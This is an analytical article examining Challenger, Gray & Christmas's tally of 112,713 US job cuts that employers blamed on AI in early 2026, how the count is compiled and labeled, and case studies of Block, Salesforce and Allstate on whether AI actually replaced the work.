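# The 112,713 US job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026, and whether AI caused them

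## What the 112,713 figure counts and how it is made

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm in Chicago, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. It sorts the cuts by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. The firm's *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026), published on 6 August, lists 477,033 cuts for January to July 2026 and puts 112,713 of them, about 24%, under "Artificial Intelligence". AI was the reason given for the most cuts, ahead of "Market/Economic Conditions" with 90,075.

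On 19 October, the trade publication Human Resources Director printed the figure again in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), next to a statement from an economist at Lightcast, a labor market data company, who did not see AI replacing workers en masse. The article correctly dates the figure "through July 2026", but readers who see it in an October headline can easily mistake it for that month's total. October's cuts for all reasons came to 43,994, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the firm's release on the November figures. By the end of November, the 2026 count of cuts blamed on AI had reached 142,393, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

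The figure counts individual jobs, although Challenger writes that employers cited AI in 112,713 "job cut announcements". A single announcement by the payments company Visa in July covered about 2,600 of them. Here, an announced job cut is a position that an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has yet lost a job. An AI-attributed cut is an announced job cut that Challenger files under "Artificial Intelligence" because the employer gave AI as the reason.

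### The firm and its sources

Challenger is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. It also sells executive coaching. The web version of the July release, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), ends with an invitation to buy outplacement services, so the firm gains from the attention its count attracts. That attention can be considerable. The market newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes' *Challenging The Challenger Report* described bond prices rallying and stocks falling when the October 2025 report came out. The firm's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its headlines, but it is hardly evidence that the firm inflates its totals. The July 2026 headline was that layoffs had plunged to their lowest monthly total in two years.

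Challenger does not explain in its July report where it finds the announcements it counts. CME Group (2025), an exchange operator that publishes a calendar of economic releases, describes the count as based on mass-layoff data from state departments of labor. Such data would consist largely of WARN notices, the advance notices that the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires from larger employers.

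The WARN Act requires notice of only some layoffs. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022) describe the rules in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper. An employer with 100 or more employees must give at least 60 days' written notice before it closes a site where 50 or more full-time workers will lose their jobs, or lays off 500 or more workers at one site. A layoff of 50 to 499 requires notice only if it affects at least a third of the workforce, which the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* specifies as a third of employment at the site. An office of 1,000 people can therefore lay off 300 of them without federal notice. Some states have stricter rules. New York, for example, requires 90 days' notice and covers smaller firms and smaller layoffs.

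CME Group's description of the sources cannot be complete. The July report includes an entry for twelve nurses in the Bronx, far below the federal threshold for layoff notices, and Challenger links that entry to a union's press release and a newspaper article. Visa's cut came to light through a staff memo and a Bloomberg News report. Challenger most likely combines company statements and press coverage with state notices, in proportions it does not give. On the same page, CME Group also wrongly calls the count "basically a rehash" of the weekly jobless claims. Those claims come from workers who have applied for unemployment benefits, while Challenger's count comes from employers' plans.

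### How an announcement becomes an entry

Once Challenger has found an announcement, it needs the number of job cuts, which the employer often supplies. Even a clear announcement can leave that number uncertain. Visa announced cuts of 7% of its workforce, which the trade publication People Matters reported as around 2,600 jobs worldwide. Outlook Business gives Visa's headcount at the end of 2025 as 34,100, and 7% of that is about 2,400. The difference may come from rounding or from hiring since then.

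Employers announce some cuts as a range or over several years. Challenger, Gray & Christmas says that in those cases it "records the announced figure", but it does not say which end of a range it uses. For example, CFi.CN reports that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. Because the plan gives a percentage range over four years, any single number recorded for it would be a matter of convention. Challenger's rule also means that a multi-year plan can be counted in full in the month it is announced, years before the last jobs are cut.

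Challenger seems to date job cuts by when they become public. The Bronx nurses received their letters on 28 May, their union went public on 1 July, and their jobs were to end on 12 July; Challenger discussed the case among July's cuts. The firm records whichever location the announcement gives, either that of the layoff or that of the corporate headquarters. California's 93,722 cuts through July may therefore include jobs in other states at companies headquartered in California.

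Finally, Challenger sorted the 2026 cuts by reason under 25 headings. The table shows the six largest headings, plus those that concern technology or the lack of any explanation.

| Reason, as Challenger, Gray & Christmas labels it | Cuts, January to July 2026 | Share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 112,713 | 23.6% |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 90,075 | 18.9% |
| Closing | 84,630 | 17.7% |
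| Restructuring | 57,476 | 12.0% |
| Contract Loss | 40,758 | 8.5% |
| Cost-Cutting | 34,702 | 7.3% |
| No Reason Provided | 1,837 | 0.4% |
| Technological Update (automation) | 1,353 | 0.3% |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 12 | under 0.1% |
| All 25 reasons | 477,033 | 100% |

The headings mix reasons for job cuts with descriptions of them. "Tariffs" and "Avian Flu" name something that happened to the employer. "Closing" describes what the employer did without giving a reason. "Restructuring" and "Cost-Cutting" could describe almost any layoff, including one in which software took over the work. The firm also adds headings in response to events. It has tracked AI separately only since 2023, and this year's list includes the expiry of a tax credit for electric vehicles. Some cuts connected to AI may therefore be counted under the vaguer headings, just as some cuts under "Artificial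 Intelligence" may have little to do with it.

Only 0.4% of the total falls under "No Reason Provided." Either employers nearly always give a reason in public, or Challenger's staff often infer one from the context. Challenger does not describe how much interpretation goes into assigning reasons.

### Two coding decisions from July

The firm discusses two borderline questions with unusual candor in its July report, and this discussion is the best available evidence of how it decides.

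Visa attributed its 7% reduction to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger treats this as the straightforward case, counting the cuts under AI. Press accounts give a more mixed explanation. Fox Business' *Visa slashes thousands of jobs in efficiency push* reports that the chief executive, Ryan McInerney, gave the emergence of AI a key role in his memo to staff. It also cites a person familiar with the matter who told Bloomberg that AI had reduced repetitive tasks and sped up product development but was not the only factor. People Matters quotes McInerney telling employees that most of the eliminated roles were in technology and product teams and that the aim was to position Visa for growth. Outlook Business, also citing Bloomberg, describes a broader strategy of cutting costs and moving the money to priorities, particularly AI. It adds that Visa's workforce had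 grown by 8% in the year before.

A coder reading these accounts could reasonably have chosen "Restructuring" or "Cost-Cutting". Challenger also uses a single AI heading for two different causes. AI can do a dismissed employee's work, or spending on AI can compete with that employee's salary in the budget. Visa's announcement has traces of both.

In the second case, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the jobs of twelve utilization review nurses, who read patients' charts and make the case to insurers that the care was necessary. In a press release, *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) accused the hospital of replacing them with AI-powered software from Datavant. The union also filed a class-action grievance. Whether this counted as replacing workers with AI mattered because the nurses' new contract, won after a 41-day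 strike, would require the hospital to meet union leaders if it did.

In Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), a senior vice president at the hospital called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and would say only that Montefiore is always investing in new technology. A spokesperson described the product as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Ajita Mathew, a nurse at the hospital, recalled managers saying that Datavant was not AI and that someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send them to the insurer, but she could not tell whether a nurse or a machine would do this.

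Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that Datavant advertises AI tools on its website, and noted that the hospital had not made clear what it was using. The firm counted the twelve job cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category it reserves for companies that say new technology was the main reason for layoffs and allude to AI without tying it directly to the cuts. Montefiore fits that definition only loosely, because the allusion to AI came from the union and Datavant's marketing, and the passage of the dismissal letter printed by the Bronx Times gives no reason for the layoffs.

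The twelve jobs make no difference to a total of 477,033, but the decision about them shows that Challenger relies on the employer's account. Visa attributed its cuts to AI, and Challenger counted them that way without checking whether the software could do the work. Montefiore disputed the union's account, so its cuts were left out of the AI column, although the people who had done the work were convinced that software would take it over. The column therefore records the reasons employers give rather than the actual causes. Human Resources Director likewise describes the whole count as no independent measure of what drove each cut. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) is less careful, saying that AI was "responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans in 2025.

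The "possibly AI" heading matters more for comparisons over time. Challenger put 20,219 cuts there in 2025 but only the twelve from Montefiore in the first seven months of 2026. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says companies have gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it", which would move cuts from this heading to the main AI one. Part of this year's increase in AI-attributed cuts may therefore reflect a change in how employers talk. That change cannot explain the whole increase, because even if all 20,219 cuts had counted as AI, the 2025 total would have been 75,055, well below the 112,713 announced by July 2026. Andy Challenger also expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape, so a later fall in the count could also partly reflect a change in wording.

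### Mixed reasons, jobs abroad and cuts that never happen

Most large layoffs have more than one reason, as Visa's did, and Challenger does not say how it handles them. The 25 headings add up to exactly 477,033, so the firm counts each job once, under one heading, but it is unclear whether it ever divides a single announcement between two headings. Its definition of the "possibly AI" heading refers to the "main reason", which suggests that it assigns all the cuts in an announcement to the dominant explanation. If so, when a company cites both AI and falling sales, either all of its cuts or none of them count toward the AI total, depending on which reason it mentions first.

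It is also unclear whether the count can include jobs outside the United States. Challenger says it counts cuts by "U.S.-based employers", but it doesn't specify where the jobs must be and states no rule on foreign jobs. Visa's 2,600 cuts, for example, were worldwide, and Challenger does not publish its individual entry for the company. Challenger's total for all financial firms rose from 1,120 in June to 3,157 in July. If it classed Visa as financial, the July total was large enough to include all 2,600 cuts, but counting only a smaller US share could have produced a similar rise. Including foreign jobs could make a large difference for multinational technology companies, and the technology sector accounts for 149,023 of the year's cuts through July.

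An announced job cut does not always mean that a worker is dismissed. According to CME Group, an announcement can include eliminating open positions, withdrawing earlier hiring plans and reducing the current workforce. An employer may make the cuts immediately, later, or never if circumstances change, and may rely on attrition, which means leaving posts empty as people quit or retire. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025) notes that some reductions consist of workers who will accept early retirement or similar offers, and this year's table separately lists 9,819 cuts under voluntary severance and buyouts. Challenger does not describe any later check on whether employers carried out their plans.

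The count also misses most job losses, because it covers the small part that large organizations announce in public. CME Group warns that it leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period, and a small business that lets two people go will rarely announce it. The standard official measure is the "layoffs and discharges" series in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly estimate of how many workers employers have dismissed. Krolikowski and Lunsford put that series at about 17 million a year for private employers between 2014 and 2018. Challenger's totals for the same years average 513,000, or about 3% of that number. The comparison is rough, since Challenger includes government jobs and planned cuts that may never happen.

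### How well the totals track actual job loss

A count that covers 3% of layoffs can still be a good guide to whether layoffs are rising. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, tests this by comparing Challenger's quarterly totals with layoffs and discharges in JOLTS. The post adjusts the totals for the season, which Challenger does not do, because announcements bunch at certain times of year. The author found it hard to tell by eye whether the announcements came first. He then ran a Granger causality test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. With the pandemic period left out, the announcements did help to predict layoffs, a result significant at the 1% level. "Causality" here means predictive value. The post does not say how large the improvement is, so the link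 could be real but too weak to be of much use in any one quarter.

In November 2025 the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) judged that the relationship between Challenger's announcements and actual layoffs had loosened, and that WARN filings were the better leading indicator. Announced cuts had risen from 54,064 in September to 153,074 in October, then fell to 71,321 in November. WARN filings also rose in October, but by less. Yardeni QuickTakes pointed out that initial jobless claims, the weekly number of new applications for unemployment benefits, had fallen to an estimated 218,000 in the last full week of October from 231,000 the week before. That comparison is a little unfair to Challenger, because a cut announced in October may produce a claim in January. The claims figures were also Bloomberg's estimates, since a government shutdown had interrupted the official ones. The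 episode does show how far a few large announcements can move one month's total.

The more rigorous work at the Federal Reserve covers related data sources. Krolikowski and Lunsford collected about 75,000 WARN notices from 33 states and built a national series from them. Its correlation with JOLTS layoffs was 0.81 at establishments with 50 or more employees and 0.38 at smaller ones (1 would be a perfect match). Notices also rose one to two months before unemployment claims, as a 60-day notice period would predict. Like the announcements Challenger counts, WARN notices don't commit employers to the layoffs, so this is fair evidence that advance statements of intent can be informative about large employers. The evidence applies only partly to Challenger, because a WARN notice is a legal document with a site, a date and an expected number of workers, and an employer who files one too late can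 owe back pay. A press statement about becoming leaner by 2030 has no such legal requirements or penalty.

In *Tracking Real Time Layoffs with SEC Filings*, Crane, Green and colleagues (2024) counted layoffs from 8-K filings, the forms on which listed US companies report major events to the securities regulator. The resulting series moved closely with the business cycle and other layoff indicators, and some filings appeared before the same firm's WARN notice. Both this work and the tests of Challenger's totals concern how many jobs employers cut and when. Neither checks employers' stated reasons against what happened in the workplace, so even if Challenger's totals correlated perfectly with JOLTS, the attribution of 112,713 cuts to AI would still depend on what employers said.

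## How the AI count rose and fell from 2023 to November 2026

Challenger, Gray & Christmas began listing AI as a separate reason for job cuts in 2023. By the end of 2025, employers had blamed AI for 71,825 cuts, according to the firm's *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), and 54,836 of those came in 2025. The other 16,989 were about 1% of the 1.48 million cuts that employers announced in 2023 and 2024. In the first eleven months of 2026, AI's share of announced cuts was 21%.

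The table compares AI-attributed cuts with all announced cuts. The AI figures for January to August 2025, January and February 2026, and September 2026 are differences between Challenger's published totals.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1.1% |
| January to August 2025 | 10,375 | 892,362 | 1.2% |
| September 2025 | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% |
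| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| **All of 2025** | **54,836** | **1,206,374** | **4.5%** |
| January and February 2026 | 12,304 | 156,742 | 7.8% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
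| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| **January to July 2026** | **112,713** | **477,033** | **23.6%** |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9.2% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| **January to November 2026** | **142,393** | **692,510** | **20.6%** |

A September 2026 count of 3,961 AI-attributed cuts is consistent with other published figures. It brings the AI total to 120,136, which is 21.0% of the 573,195 cuts for all reasons through that month reported in CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026). 李 (2026), in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, also puts AI's share at about 21%.

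### A few months supply most of the total

April and May 2026 account for 60,069 of the 112,713 cuts, or 53%, and May alone for about a third. Cuts were even more concentrated in 2025, when October supplied 57% of the year's AI total. By that December, the monthly count had fallen to 142. August, September and October 2026 together added 8,688 cuts, fewer than July alone. Multiplying the May 2026 count by twelve would have predicted 463,000 AI-attributed cuts a year, while the same calculation for October 2026 would have predicted 15,000.

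AI's rank among the reasons employers gave doesn't track these swings well. AI was the most cited reason every month from March to July, and Challenger mentioned the five-month run in its July headline, but by then the AI count had fallen 72% from its May peak. AI stayed in first place because cuts for other reasons were falling too, and its share of the total rose slightly between June and July. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026) reports that AI-attributed cuts fell by two-thirds in August while total cuts rose by more than half. AI dropped to fourth place, behind restructuring, economic conditions and closings.

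Such jumps come mostly from the size of a few announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025) gives a rare count of the separate plans behind a monthly total, with nearly 450 in October 2025 and just under 400 in September. The number of plans rose by roughly an eighth while the number of cuts nearly tripled.

### Which employers were behind the peaks

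Without Challenger's individual entries, identifying the employers requires indirect evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) named UPS, Amazon and Target among the companies with large layoffs around October 2025, but did not say which of them blamed AI. The breakdowns by industry and state in Challenger's October release narrow the possibilities.

Warehousing companies announced 47,878 job cuts in October 2025, up from 984 in September, and Georgia had 46,710. Both figures probably consist largely of cuts by UPS, which has its headquarters in Atlanta. There were too many UPS cuts to fit within the 31,039 attributed to AI that month, but they would fit within the 50,437 attributed to "Cost-Cutting". Technology companies announced 33,281 cuts, and Washington state, where Amazon is based, had 40,108. Amazon is therefore the most likely source of the majority of October's AI-attributed cuts.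 If so, one company accounted for a large part of the AI total for all of 2025.

The peak of April and May 2026 is harder to trace to particular companies than to an industry. CFi.CN names the payments company Block, the social media company Snap and the software maker Atlassian among the technology firms that announced large layoffs in 2026 and cited AI, but it does not say how many jobs each cut or in which month. CME Group (2026) lists 38,242 technology cuts for May, nearly 40% of the month's total, followed by 6,909 in transportation. May was the technology sector's highest month for layoffs in two years (James, 2026).

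### How much of the count is technology

The monthly releases contain no table that crosses industry with reason, so technology's exact share of the AI-attributed cuts is unknown. In several months, however, the two totals are strikingly close:

| Month | Technology cuts, all reasons | AI-attributed cuts, all industries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 33,281 | 31,039 |
| March 2026 | 18,720 | 15,341 |
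| May 2026 | 38,242 | 38,579 |
| June 2026 | 15,503 | 14,029 |
| July 2026 | 9,867 | 10,970 |
| August 2026 | 6,103 | 3,462 |
| September 2026 | 10,799 | 3,961 |
| November 2026 | 6,949 | 20,992 |

Most of the 112,713 cuts very probably came from technology companies, though no one outside Challenger, Gray & Christmas can say whether that means 70% or 95%. Similar totals in the technology and AI columns don't prove that both counted the same jobs, but the columns rose and fell together for months, and Andy Challenger said in the July release that AI-related cutting had been "limited outside of the Tech sector". Health care had announced 34,426 cuts by the end of July, the third most of any industry, yet the firm had only ever filed one health care announcement under AI, for 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth provider in October 2025.

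Technology companies announced 149,023 job cuts through July. Even if all 112,713 cuts blamed on AI had been in technology, employers would not have blamed AI for the other 36,310, about a quarter of the sector's total.

In September 2026, technology cuts rose 77% from August but the AI count hardly moved, so technology companies must have given some other reason for at least 6,838 of their 10,799 cuts. In June and July, the AI count was large enough that nearly all of the sector's cuts could have been blamed on AI. The companies that cut in September may have had different problems, or technology companies may have become warier of mentioning AI. The totals are not detailed enough to tell which, but they show that a halt in technology cuts cannot be the only reason the AI count fell in the autumn.

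### The November rebound

In November 2026 the AI count rose from 1,265 to 20,992, its highest since May, and this time most of the cuts came from outside the technology sector. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for all reasons. Even if they blamed AI for every one, other industries accounted for the remaining 14,043, two-thirds of the month's AI count.

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) attributes the rise to consumer products makers and insurers, and names Procter & Gamble and Allstate as companies that cited AI. Blumenfeld reports total announced cuts of 16,807 at consumer products companies, their most in any month since at least 2012, and 5,711 at insurers, the most on record and slightly above the 5,459 of November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger said the difference was "who is citing" AI.

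This is the best evidence so far that AI has become a reason for cuts outside technology, but such cuts may be less widespread than they seem. Ohio led all states in November with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble is based in Cincinnati, so that one company, whose plan runs to 2030, may account for most of the consumer products total and well over half of the month's AI count.

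Procter & Gamble had already appeared in the August release, which listed 10,057 consumer products cuts, driven by its announcements and those of the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. AI-attributed cuts across all industries came to 3,462 that month. At least 6,595 of the consumer products cuts were therefore attributed to other reasons, most likely restructuring, which rose from 2,815 cuts in July to 16,173 in August. By November, AI had become a much more prominent reason given for the industry's cuts.

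### The fall in total cuts since 2025

Total announced job cuts fell while cuts attributed to AI rose. Employers announced 806,383 cuts in the first seven months of 2025 and 477,033 in the same months of 2026, a fall of 41%. This fall alone does not show that the labor market improved sharply or that AI did little harm.

Most of the fall, however, reflects an unusual event in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, drove large reductions in the federal workforce early that year. Challenger recorded 292,294 government cuts through July 2025 and 20,752 through July 2026. Taking the Government sector out of both years gives:

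- 2025: 806,383 − 292,294 = 514,089
- 2026: 477,033 − 20,752 = 456,281

Excluding government, the fall is 11% instead of 41%, and government accounts for 82% of the overall decline. Even the 11% includes some federal effects, because Challenger lists cuts by contractors and by charities that lost federal grants under those employers' own industries rather than under government.

The 11% also depends on the month in which the comparison ends. Challenger, Gray & Christmas calculated that announced cuts outside government were down 15% through August. Through November, the same subtraction gives a fall of about 22%, from 862,730 in 2025 to 668,716 in 2026, mainly because the comparison now includes October 2025, when cuts were very heavy.

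The mix of reasons also changed during that decline. If no government employer blamed AI, cuts outside government for reasons other than AI fell by 32%, from about 503,700 in the first seven months of 2025 to about 343,600 in the same months of 2026, while AI-attributed cuts rose by about 102,000. These totals would be the same whether ordinary layoffs became rarer and AI caused new ones, or employers who would have blamed restructuring or the economy in 2025 blamed AI in 2026.

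### How much of the rise is a change of label

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* reported 17,375 AI-attributed cuts for the first nine months of 2025, including 7,000 announced in September. The total through August was therefore 10,375, and the total through July was no higher. A year later the count was 112,713, about eleven times as high.

By the end of September 2025, the firm had also recorded 20,219 cuts under technological updates, its total for that year and almost twice the number it had recorded under AI before September. The two equivalent headings for 2026, "automation" and "possibly AI", covered only 1,365 cuts through July. Adding these headings to AI gives 30,594 cuts in 2025 and 114,078 in 2026, or 3.7 times as many.

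The next table repeats both comparisons for later cutoffs. It assumes that Challenger added nothing to the technological headings after August 2026, when they still stood at 1,365.

| Count from January through | AI only, 2025 | AI only, 2026 | Rise | With technological updates, 2025 | With technological updates, 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 10,375 | 112,713 | 10.9 times | 30,594 | 114,078 | 3.7 times |
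| September | 17,375 | 120,136 | 6.9 times | 37,594 | 121,501 | 3.2 times |
| October | 48,414 | 121,401 | 2.5 times | 68,633 | 122,766 | 1.8 times |
| November | 54,694 | 142,393 | 2.6 times | 74,913 | 143,758 | 1.9 times |

The July row includes all 20,219 cuts, though some may have come in August or September 2025. If so, the combined rise through July was somewhat more than 3.7 times. The September row avoids this problem because Challenger had recorded all of the cuts by then, and it shows a similar result.

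The elevenfold figure is correct, but it shrinks by two-thirds if the technological updates count as AI, and by three-quarters if the comparison runs through October, which brings in the 2025 peak. The increase through November, 160%, is a better single measure of the growth in AI-attributed cuts because it covers nearly all of both years, including a large peak in each.

So some of the early growth probably came from cuts that the firm would have put under a vaguer technological heading a year before. The firm also changed its list of headings. Its table for 2025 has a single technological heading, "possibly AI". The table in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June Layoffs Cool to 45,849, Down 53% From May* (2026) has only "automation", and the firm used "possibly AI" again in July for the Montefiore nurses. A cut that the firm called a technological update in early 2025 might have been counted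 under AI in 2026, even if the employer had used the same words.

Relabeling between these headings has a limited effect on the increase in job cuts, though. Over the first seven months, the increase was about 102,300 cuts counting AI alone and about 83,500 including technological updates, so more than four-fifths of it remains. The ratio falls so steeply because the starting figure for AI alone was tiny.

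Relabeling from the larger categories could matter much more. Employers blamed "restructuring" alone for 133,611 cuts in 2025, and the tables don't show how many of those involved AI that the employers chose not to mention. Even proof of relabeling would not show what caused the cuts. A company that blamed restructuring in 2025 and AI in 2026 may have been hiding AI's role in the first year or exaggerating it in the second.

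## The case that AI is now doing the work

Employers who blame AI for job cuts may be right. AI systems can now do many tasks that employees used to do, so a business that adopts them may need fewer people for the same work. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, made this argument in February 2026 when he announced cuts of more than 4,000 jobs. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote in a letter to shareholders quoted by Banking Dive. He added that a "significantly smaller team" using Block's own tools could "do more and do it better".

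Other employers have made the same claim more briefly. The home-services marketplace Angi cut about 350 jobs in January "in light of AI-driven efficiency improvements", according to *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), which has been updated since publication. In July, the head of the travel division at the German insurer Allianz attributed job cuts to the growing use of AI, Reuters reported in *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026).

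### How a team can shrink before AI takes over a whole job

AI rarely takes over all the tasks in a job, but it can still reduce the number of people an employer needs. For example, a company might have ten customer support agents who each work 40 hours a week. An AI system could answer three-quarters of their routine questions and halve the time they spend writing up cases, but the agents would then have to check its work.

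| Task | Weekly hours per agent without AI | Weekly hours per agent with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 20 | 5 |
| Difficult cases | 12 | 12 |
| Writing up cases | 8 | 4 |
| Checking the AI's work | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 24 |

The team's work falls from 400 hours a week to 240, enough for six full-time agents. The employer can cut four jobs even though people still do part of every task. The employees who lose their jobs may not be the ones whose work the software took over. Fortune (2026) described a woman who joined Block to build AI and lost her job in the cuts a few weeks later.

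A smaller team also needs less management and coordination. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, while a team of six has 15. Dorsey credited "smaller and flatter teams" along with the AI tools, and part of that benefit would come from any staff cut, even one unrelated to AI.

The four posts disappear only if the amount of work stays about the same. If customers bring two-thirds more cases, the team is back to 400 hours and needs all ten agents. The AI also has to be reliable. If each agent spends 11 hours a week checking and repairing the AI's work instead of three, the saving halves and only two posts can go. The employer must also be able to pool the hours saved. Ten agents who each cover a different language might all have 16 hours to spare, but the company would still need every one of them.

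An employer could use the time AI saves for better service, more sales or shorter queues, so evidence of saved time does not show how many jobs AI removes. The argument that AI caused job cuts is most convincing when an employer can name the work, show how much of it the software does, and show that demand for it has not grown enough to keep everyone busy.

### Block's 4,000 cuts

Block owns Cash App, a consumer payments app, and Square, which provides payment systems to merchants. Dorsey said on 26 February that Block's staff would fall from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Most of the cuts were due in the first quarter, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted all of Block's cuts in February, they made up about a third of the AI-attributed cuts for January and February combined.

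Block's gross profit rose 24% to $2.87 billion in the quarter it reported alongside the cuts, with strong growth at Cash App (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so falling sales are not an obvious alternative explanation. In his note to staff, which NewsX reproduces, Dorsey said that the business was strong and profitability was improving, "but something has changed". He expected most other companies to reach the same conclusion.

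Block also had an AI system that its employees were already using. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) names Goose, which the company built itself. Goose is an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps and uses other programs to do it. Dhanji Prasanna, then Block's chief technology officer, said on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in October 2025 that the engineers who used AI most reported saving eight to ten hours a week.

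Saving eight to ten hours frees 20% to 25% of a 40-hour week, but Block cut about 40% of its jobs, including many outside engineering. Better tools between October and February could explain some of the difference, and so could flatter teams. Block may also have dropped some work, or had more staff than it needed before any AI arrived.

Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026), "I don't think this is about bloat," and said the aim was to give teams better tools. Fortune reported that Block's gross profit per employee rose from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets.

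Most of that expected doubling comes from having fewer employees. If gross profit stayed at its 2025 level, cutting staff from 10,000 to 6,000 would raise gross profit per employee from $1 million to $1.67 million. To reach $2 million, Block would also have to increase gross profit by about 20%. That is a demanding target with 40% fewer people, but it was still a prediction when the company made the cuts. The rise between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence because it had already happened, though gross profit per employee also rises when a company raises prices or sells more of a profitable product.

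Block's history gives some reason to doubt Ahuja's denial. The company had about 3,835 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to the financial news site Parameter. Even after the cuts, it would have roughly 50% more employees than in 2019. Bloomberg reports that Block began restructuring in 2024, while its share price lagged, and made rolling job cuts that it often tied to performance. Fortune (2026) reports that the shares rose more than 20% before the market opened on the day after the much larger cut in February.

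None of this rules out AI as a cause. A company can have too many employees and also have software that does some of their work, and the software may be why it finally cuts jobs. Block's case is evidence that AI made a smaller company possible, but much weaker evidence that AI was already doing the work of 4,000 people when they lost their jobs.

### Salesforce's support staff

AI's work can be measured more directly in customer support, because companies count conversations and record how they end. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, put its AI system, Agentforce, on its help site in October 2024. Salesforce said that by February 2025 Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations there and resolved 84% of them, and that 2% had needed a person.

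Marc Benioff, the chief executive, told the investor Logan Bartlett in an interview later that year that support had gone from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". This resembles the numerical example above, at 900 times the scale. Software took over many of the routine questions, people handled the rest, and the company needed 44% fewer support staff.

Salesforce told reporters that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to fill every support post that became vacant, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work. So not all of the 4,000 posts were cut through dismissals. A post left empty because software answers the questions is still one that AI removed, but the distinction matters to anyone who uses announced job cuts to estimate how many people AI has put out of work.

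Benioff also said that over 26 years Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers because it did not have enough people. A company with that much neglected work can use AI to do more of it instead of cutting staff. Salesforce used AI to do some of this work, but it also cut some staff.

If Agentforce resolved 84% of conversations and passed 2% to a person, the remaining 14% ended in some other way, and some of those customers may have given up. Salesforce also sells Agentforce to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to say the product replaced thousands of support workers. Still, a fall from 9,000 support workers to 5,000 is large, and it is much clearer than at Block which work AI does, which system does it and how much it is used.

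### Allstate and Acrisure

The insurer Allstate linked job cuts to AI in November 2026, but neither 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) nor Human Resources Director gives a number. Challenger's total for all insurers that month was a record 5,711, so any Allstate cuts it filed under insurance can't exceed that.

Allstate has been more specific about the technology. In August it introduced ALLIE (Allstate's Large Language Intelligent Ecosystem). On 4 November its chief executive, Tom Wilson, said that the company had expanded ALLIE to handle "millions of service calls". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026) interprets the expansion as a way to lower costs. *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026) adds that the insurer already has a customer service agent called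 Ask Allstate. An assistant that can deal with customers' insurance for them is due in early 2027.

Service calls about bills or policy documents are relevant to the argument because an employee would otherwise handle them. But "millions" is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers, the share of calls ALLIE completes alone, or the number that come back to a person. Wilson's remark could also describe either the calls ALLIE has already taken or the number it can take.

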